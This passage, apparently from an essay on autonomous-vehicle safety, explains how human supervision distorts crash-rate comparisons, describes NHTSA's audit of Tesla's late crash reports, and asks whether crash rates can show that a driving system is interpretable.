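Supervision has an even larger effect. Suppose a supervised system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. It will crash once every million miles. A driverless system that makes such a mistake once every 500,000 miles will crash twice as often, because nobody is there to catch it. The supervised system looks safer even though it makes 50 times as many mistakes. Supervision can also make the software look less safe than it is, since a driver may cause a crash that the software would have avoided.

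Crash reporting is also uneven. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports after finding that the company had submitted many of them several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Calculating a reliable crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on, which NHTSA was still requesting from Tesla in July 2026.

A car can be safe without anyone understanding how it works, so even a perfect crash rate would not show that it is interpretable. Tesla may have more useful evidence on interpretability, because it moved from a modular design to an end-to-end one while continuing to rely on cameras. Comparing its records of how engineers diagnosed faults before and after the change would avoid many of the problems of comparing Tesla with Waymo, although the software also improved in other ways over those years.
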